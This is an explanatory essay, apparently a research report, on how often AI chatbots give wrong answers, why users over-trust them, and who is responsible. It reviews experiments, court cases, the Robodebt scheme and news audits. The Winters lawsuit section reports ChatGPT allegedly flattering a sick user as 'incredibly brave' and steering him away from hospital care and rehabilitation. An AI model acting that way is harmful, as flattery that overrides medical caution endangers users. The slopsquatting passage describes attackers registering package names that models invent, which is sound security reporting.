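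Suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time, but sounds sure in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By the same calculation, the chance that a confident answer is right is 66.5/93.5, or 71%. The chatbot's confidence is therefore almost no evidence that it is right, and a user who trusts it as much as the colleague's will overestimate that chance by about 20 percentage points. These figures are invented, but *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes the same danger, that people rely on wrong output because models fail to convey their uncertainty.

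A chatbot has no reputation of its own to protect, but its provider can lose customers who discover a mistake. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a medicine. When the researchers revealed that the answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, and it fell further if the answer had been labelled high-confidence. Outside an experiment, people often never find out that an answer was wrong.

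People overestimated programs long before programs could write fluently. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a simple text-processing program that imitated a psychotherapist. Many early users reportedly believed it understood them, even after hearing about its limitations.

### What readers can tell from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 participants read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from token probabilities and didn't show to participants.

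Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations made estimates with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' hidden confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations therefore left out most of the information that would have helped the reader. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at spotting the model's errors in it.

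On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. The design exaggerates this somewhat, because the researchers chose questions across the full range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and everyday questions are often easier.

In a further experiment, the group varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People seem to have taken length as a sign of quality, just as they may take a precise date or street name as a sign of knowledge.

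### People with chatbots, and chatbots alone

People can use an answering system badly even when they don't believe it too much. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to act out, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly web search and their own knowledge.

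| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that the models' advantage was lost in two ways. First, a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with incomplete information. Second, users failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions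 at random. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that readers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But many others dropped a correct suggestion, so misplaced trust can't be the main explanation for the poor results.

Two users described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's conversation, so they had no sign that the advice was inconsistent.

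The models date from 2024, and nobody in the study was actually ill. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a developer would need to test this on real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the share that named a relevant condition rose to 61%, and the results for each scenario didn't predict how real people had done.

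### Automation bias and reasonable trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, but it is difficult to decide how much reliance is too much.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and its user, working alone, would be right 60% of the time. A user who always follows the system gets 95 answers in a hundred right and catches none of the five errors. Always following it is reasonable here, because overriding it at random would make the user less accurate. It becomes a bias when the user ignores a visible sign of error, or skips a check that would take little effort compared with the harm from a mistake.

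People who often agree with a machine aren't necessarily gullible. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants answering multiple-choice questions chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done better by agreeing more often.

Specialists have more knowledge of their own to check a system's answer against, but deferring to it can still make them less accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. They changed their answer to match the system's in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about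 7%. This rate understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right. Time pressure didn't change how often the experts switched wrongly, but it seemed to make their errors larger.

One long-standing explanation is limited attention. Okumura cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and military work, in which Parasuraman and Manzey found that people skip independent checks especially when they have a lot else to think about. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

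This is a problem whenever a person checks a machine that is usually right. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each of 1,000 answers, 50 hours in all, and becomes less attentive as errors become rarer. In this table, the shares of errors caught are invented for illustration.

| Answers that are wrong | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
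| 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 | 25 hours |

Between the top two rows, the system's errors fall from 200 to 50, yet just as many get past the reviewer. In the bottom row, the reviewer works for more than half a week to find each error, so their attention would understandably slip. An employer who counts only the errors caught might conclude that the system has become nearly perfect. Planting known errors among the answers would give the reviewer more to find and show the employer what share the reviewer misses.

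### Does "I'm not sure, but" work?

A simple remedy is to make the answer sound less sure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by asking 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine, whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

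| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Did their own web search | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58.4%* | 74.2% | 92.9% | – |

*How often people who never saw the system's answers happened to give the same ones.

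First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points, which made up most of the accuracy users had lost by using the system. People without the system did at least as well as users who saw the hedges, because nearly all of them searched the web themselves.

The hedges helped even though the researchers placed them at random, so that a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. Within the first-person group, people were right about as often on hedged answers (76%) as on plain ones (74%). The hedges seem to have worked as a general reminder to be careful, and people searched the web more often after seeing one. Such a reminder might wear off if people saw it every day.

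The paper concludes that the exact wording matters, since only the first-person hedges had a significant effect on accuracy. A direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge weakens that conclusion, because it found no significant difference in accuracy or agreement. However, people were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges than with the other kind. A provider that adopts first-person hedges to improve accuracy may therefore lose users to a competitor whose chatbot always sounds sure.

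Hedges should work better if they appear when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve. They could tell that an answer was likely to be wrong but had no better one to replace it with, so a well-placed hedge is most useful to someone who can check another source.

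### Labels and highlighting

Interfaces can also show confidence separately from the text. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, some screenshots carried a label such as "high confidence" or "85%", and others carried one such as "low confidence" or "30%". On average, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence label at 3.77 out of 5, and those with a low-confidence label at 3.62.

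That is a tiny effect, but whether an answer was correct had an equally small one. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An inaccurate label could therefore cancel out whatever people noticed about the content. One of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol that was five times too high.

The effect may be weak partly because people don't agree on what such a label means. In interviews, eight users interpreted "85%" differently, as the chance that the answer was right, the proportion of the answer that was right, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the check the label was supposed to prompt: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

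More detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help people answer correctly. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with a model's help. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each response, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. The highlighting made people agree with the model more. The scores for reasoning steps led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

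### Explanations and sources

An explanation should help, since a reader can check whether it makes sense. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and clickable sources on 308 people. They used factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, and again made half the system's answers wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
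|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions with tempting wrong answers.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so the format in the table that helped people least in catching errors is also very common.

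Some explanations contradicted the answers they supported. For example, one included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Contradictions like this reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 70%, so most people still accepted an answer they could have refuted with the numbers on the screen.

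Explanations don't reliably protect specialists from wrong answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Sources only help people who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. In a survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% of 1,000 American chatbot users said they check answers at least some of the time. In the hedging experiment, however, people reported using the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions but clicked on a link for only about one-third. Some had read only the titles of the links. A list of references can reassure people who never open it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research in which even fabricated or irrelevant references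 raised trust until somebody checked them.

The sources in the 2025 experiment were also real and mostly accurate. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a source seems to support a wrong answer. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answers.

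The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the system was useful overall. But when a doctor was right and the system was wrong, doctors who saw no support for the system's answer in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported the system did so in only 8 of 23.

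These are small numbers, and the researchers didn't assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have read the citation more generously. Trusting supported answers was sensible on average, since the system was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors saw support and 66% of the others. It helped the doctors correct their own mistakes but also left them vulnerable to misleading citations.

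### Warnings and forced checks

Providers display general warnings that chatbots can make mistakes. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers anyway, though they also cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. A permanent notice at the bottom of the screen is the same under right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check.

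A stronger measure, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, is to make people think before they can accept an answer, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own first. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), this may curb overreliance but takes more effort. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues had to record their own answer before they saw the system's, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. The study had no group that saw the system's answer first, so nobody can say how many more they would have given up without that step.

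Trials with doctors also suggest that a human check doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. A hospital that adds a doctor's review to catch the system's errors would need to measure whether the review catches more errors than it introduces.

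## Harm from wrong answers

Harm usually occurs when someone acts on a wrong answer they can't easily check, and the damage appears later and elsewhere, where the system doesn't detect it. For instance, someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice may fall ill the next day, after the conversation has ended.

Breaking this chain at any step before the last prevents the harm. The system can decline to answer, the recipient or someone else can check the answer, or a rule can stop people from acting on unchecked answers. After harm has occurred, a report of the error that reaches the people who run the system can still protect later recipients.

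### Invented cases in court

Courts keep the best records of this kind of harm, because the opposing side has a reason to check citations and judges record their findings in writing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected court decisions involving hallucinated material since April 2025 in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on such material, typically a citation of a case that doesn't exist. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes including them as a judgement call. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

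An early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research because, they said, their subscription to a research service gave them too little access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including one called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also generated.

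In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He punished them for the original mistake, for failing to check the cases, and for defending the cases after they were challenged.

The lawyers could have found out within minutes that the cases were fake by looking them up in court records. Asking ChatGPT for the full text may have felt like a check, but ChatGPT had also produced the citations. The airline's lawyers caught the fake cases before the court could rely on them, so the damage was mostly wasted time, a fine and public embarrassment.

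The database has grown quickly. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 1,545 on 4 June, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software company Vaquill. Press reports in June gave 1,598 as the number of American cases, but that was probably the worldwide total, since the American count was still below 1,500 in October. The latest figure is 2,334, from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

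Robert also reports that the number of cases has been falling. The database lists 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth quarter up to 23 November. The recent figures are incomplete because some decisions are added late. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it lists only 117 for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. However, additions slowed from about 5 a day over the summer to 3.4 a day in the autumn, so at least part of the decline is probably real.

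Meanwhile, more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, fake citations per use must be falling faster than the totals. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

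Most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They may not know where to look up a case, so they may be less able to check an answer than the lawyers in *Mata* were. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, which offers free tools for checking citations against court records. These tools can easily expose a case that doesn't exist, but a real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch because somebody has to read it.

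Answers from specialist software also need checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases even though they retrieve real sources. It also mentions that one American state's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Such a rule requires a check before the court might act on the answer.

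In October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee's list of suspected and confirmed UK cases of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases of undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of these cases, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

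The Bureau's count also includes cases that don't involve wrong answers. In one, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot turn interviews with a mother into the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could produce. The Court of Appeal condemned this, but the problem was the officer's request.

### A pastor's embolism

Health advice is harder to check than a citation, and no opposing party has a reason to check it. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a Florida man, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July 2026 over advice that he says nearly killed him. The following account comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which gives his lawyers' side. No court has tested these claims.

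Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on GPT-4o. When he asked in October about numbness in his thigh, the reply included advice to see a healthcare provider. His lawyers say that as he used the chatbot more, such advice became rarer and eventually stopped.

On 4 June 2025 he had a dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one made him break off a sermon. Paramedics examined him and said his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT then allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. It attributed further dizziness to his nervous system "recalibrating". When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

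ChatGPT allegedly described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". Hours later, on 13 July, he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. His doctors thought it had developed because he had moved so little, and they doubted that he had dysautonomia.

If the account is accurate, the diagnosis was especially hard to correct because a patient who expects to feel dizzy while his nerves heal has no reason to take more dizziness as a warning. Acting on the answer also mostly meant staying in a chair and not seeing a doctor, so no one was there to question the decision the way a pharmacist might question a strange prescription.

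Several people could still have changed the outcome. The man's wife is a registered nurse, and members of his church urged him to get help. The paramedics provided a professional check, but their reassurance may have made the chatbot's seem more credible. The outcome would probably have been easiest to change in the conversation itself, where the chatbot should have advised him to go to hospital when his condition was worsening and he mentioned that friends had recommended it.

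His lawyers say that on 14 July, the day after the embolism, ChatGPT encouraged him to avoid the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. By then it had allegedly received unusually direct evidence that its earlier advice had failed.

The cause of the embolism is less clear than the complaint's introduction suggests. According to the complaint, the doctors also thought his earlier symptoms might have come from a series of smaller embolisms. If those caused the first dizzy spells, he had clots before he began resting in the recliner, and the advice would have delayed treatment and perhaps worsened his illness, but not caused it. His lawyers also chose which of several hundred messages to quote.

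OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. He argued that people commonly search the internet for health information, and AI can help them find clearer answers and prepare to talk to professionals. In his view, blaming chatbots alone for problems in someone's care is misguided and could keep people from useful tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* points out that OpenAI also invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health. The company has since retired GPT-4o.

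The case has joined other suits against OpenAI in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the proceeding combines suits over GPT-4o from several California counties for the stages before trial. The litigation was still going on when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026, and no ruling on Winters's claims has been reported.

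Winters wants the court to order fixed refusals for diagnosis and treatment, permanent warnings, and conversations that end automatically in a medical emergency. Fixed refusals would have stopped the alleged advice, but they would also block correct answers to everyone else. A rule that detects emergencies and tells people to go to hospital would block fewer good answers, if it worked reliably.

ArentFox Schiff cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, in which the service recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of emergency cases. Messages meant for users in a suicidal crisis failed to appear in 10 of 14 test scenarios. The cases were constructed, so they don't show how often real users get bad advice. They are still better evidence of a weakness than a lawsuit is, because the researchers chose them without knowing how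 the service would answer.

Other suits make similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, blames his fatal overdose on ChatGPT's advice about mixing drugs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that David Rosenthal of Washington alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and gave him dosage instructions, and that he was hospitalized. In both cases, as in Winters's, the alleged harm came from a series of answers that someone followed over time or in a crisis, so testing single questions could easily miss it.

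### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, pieces of code that other people publish in public registries, and they can install one with a short command. When a language model writes code, it also names the packages the code needs, and some of those names are made up.

When an answering system recommends a software package that doesn't exist, it normally does little harm. The installation fails, and the programmer notices and looks for the right package. But almost anyone can publish in a public registry, so an attacker could register an invented name in advance with malicious code behind it, and the installation would then succeed. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes it as a variant of typosquatting, an older attack in which someone registers a name one or two letters away from a real one and waits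 for a typing error. Researchers have catalogued thousands of typosquatting attacks.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) measured how often coding models that run on a user's own computer invent Python package names. The rate was between 0% and 10% on routine coding tasks and between 40% and 73% on prompts written to provoke the mistake. Across all 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code without any invented names. The routine figures are the better guide to ordinary work, though a rate near 10% would still be high for someone who asks for code all day.

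Half of the flagged names already belonged to registered packages, mostly poor imitations of well-known projects. Those packages aren't necessarily malicious, but the obvious safeguard, checking whether a package exists, would not have caught their names.

Here too, consistent errors are worse than arbitrary ones. An attacker has to guess the invented name in advance, so a name is valuable if the model gives it to many programmers and nearly useless if the model produces it once in a million attempts.

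The damage can stay hidden for a long time because the finished program may work perfectly while the malicious code runs alongside it. A company can prevent this by allowing only packages from a reviewed list. This precaution matters more where AI agents install packages themselves, since no person then sees the package name. These rates measure the opportunity for attackers, not how many attacks have succeeded.

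### Debts by averaging

Before chatbots existed, confident wrong answers from machines in Australia did more damage than any of the cases above. The government's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The debts averaged roughly A$4,000 per person.

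Robodebt compared tax records with the records of Centrelink, the welfare agency, and applied a fixed rule called income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had totals for longer periods, so the scheme spread those totals evenly across fortnights. Robodebt contained no language model, and it wasn't an answering system because nobody asked it anything.

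Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The person correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the averaged figures, though arithmetically correct, falsely suggest that they hid A$1,000 every fortnight. The rule gave the right result for anyone with steady earnings all year, so it failed mainly for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

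Recipients had difficulty checking the notices. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond to the notices because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The government passed some debts to private collectors, who had an incentive to mention how Centrelink could enforce payment. The scheme was supposed to exclude some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying them on their records often lapsed.

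People who challenged their debts often won, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government still relied on averaging alone until November 2019, although heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. SBS reports that a federal court found the method unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero.

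The people who ran Robodebt could see the damage for three years and didn't act on it, so better feedback would not have stopped the harm. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's final report, which describes people as "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides.

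People can usually ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a debt notice is backed by the power of the state. A government that used a language model to write debt notices would add a new source of error to a process that already lacks an easy way to object.

### How often answers in real use are wrong

To find out how common wrong answers are, somebody has to check a large number of answers without first knowing which ones caused trouble, because individual cases don't show how often errors occur.

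One of the largest checks of these systems so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of answers about the news that the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published with the BBC in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and journalists assessed the answers.

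| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |

The headline figure counts answers with a "significant issue", which includes missing or misleading attributions, so an answer with every fact right could still be counted. The accuracy figure, which covers made-up details and outdated information, is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer. With minor faults included, 81% of answers had some problem, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

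The products also varied widely around this average. EBU (2025) reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three must have averaged about 35%. The EBU also notes that in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier study to 37%. The products and the models behind them have changed a good deal since these studies, so none of these figures describes a current system.

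The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, because assistants compete with them for readers, but knowing their own reporting helps them judge whether an assistant has misrepresented it. They were looking for ways to continue the research regularly, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, though no second international round seems to have appeared by December 2026. Full Fact's ten-week test of British chatbot answers is the closest thing to a successor, but it covers fewer questions and only one country.

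Even a perfect audit of this kind would measure only the first step of the chain. The chance that an answer causes harm is the product of four numbers:

harm per answer = P(wrong) × P(believed, if wrong) × P(acted on, if believed) × P(damage, if acted on)

If 20% of answers are wrong (the EBU's figure), half of those convince the recipient, one in ten of the convincing ones leads to an action, and one in twenty of the actions does real damage, then one answer in 2,000 is harmful (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005). Only the 20% is a measurement. Experiments on reliance give some idea of how often wrong answers convince people, but the last two rates depend on what people do after they close the chat, and they surely differ between a question about a football result and one about chest pain. Halving the errors on a benchmark doesn't prove that harm also halves, because people may believe the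 better system more readily and ask it more serious questions.

### What case reports leave out

Lawsuits and news reports cannot establish how often answers cause harm, because they leave out the answers that did none. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, according to The Next Web. If 200 million people each asked one question a week, and one answer in a million contributed to a serious injury, there would be 200 such injuries a week, or over 10,000 a year. A few dozen lawsuits would be consistent with that rate, a far lower one, or perhaps a somewhat higher one.

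Cases can also be missing because nobody connects the harm with the answer. Winters had a written record of what ChatGPT had told him, and his doctors noted that he had relied on it. Someone who takes a slightly wrong dose for a year may never connect it with an answer they have forgotten. Courts find fake citations largely because somebody is paid to look for them, so the large number of legal cases doesn't show that most of the harm happens in law.

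Benefits are even less visible. A person who goes to hospital in time because a chatbot recommended it has no reason to sue, and the story seldom makes the news. If one health answer in 100,000 got someone to hospital in time, chatbots in the example above would help 2,000 people a week, ten times as many as their wrong answers injured. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the case reports.

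There is some evidence of benefit, such as the improved accuracy of the dermatologists whom Chanda and colleagues tested. According to ArentFox Schiff, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, reduced factual problems in health answers by 71%, based on more than 700,000 responses that doctors had reviewed. This is OpenAI's figure for its own product, and fewer errors don't necessarily make users healthier, but it suggests that evidence about GPT-4o may overstate the danger of newer models.

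The harm should also be judged against what people would otherwise have done, which is often not a visit to a good doctor. Winters's lawyers say that doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years and that he had spent many hours researching them online. Many people who represent themselves in court have to choose between a chatbot and no help. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used chatbots were no better or worse at choosing what to do than people who used their usual methods.

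To estimate the balance in real life, researchers would have to pick conversations at random, ask the users a few weeks later what they did and what happened, and compare them with similar people who had used a search engine or called a doctor.

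## Who is responsible when the answer is wrong

People usually blame an adviser who knew the advice was wrong or should have known. That test is hard to apply when an answering system makes up a fact, because nobody at the company has read the answer. The system itself can't pay damages, lose a licence or stand trial.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly like this:

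1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine follows rules it has acquired from experience, so its makers and operators can't predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. Therefore its makers and operators aren't responsible for what it does in such cases.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. Therefore nobody is.

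Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

The second premise is largely true of chatbots. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would expand PGGB as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". But the first premise is too strict. A bottling company can't predict which of its bottles will burst, but it can count how many burst in tests and decide whether to sell them. Anthropic can't list the questions that Claude Fable 5.2 will get wrong, but anyone can look up its 12% error rate on AA-Omniscience. Matthias was also thinking of machines that keep learning in use. A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so the provider can test the same model that the public will use.

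Under this reply, companies are responsible for releasing a system with a known error rate and for the precautions they take. It doesn't settle who bears the loss if the precautions were reasonable and someone still got hurt. If the law requires fault, the injured person bears the loss. Legislators can close this gap by making companies pay, or stop repeating a falsehood, without requiring proof of fault.

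### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to the real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

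In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation.

| What Moffatt had to show | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | An Air Canada representative had already admitted to "misleading words" |
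| Air Canada made it negligently | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers needn't check one part of a website against another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" is Rivers's paraphrase of this argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". The argument would be weak even if the chatbot were a person, since companies are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers.

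Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fare Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

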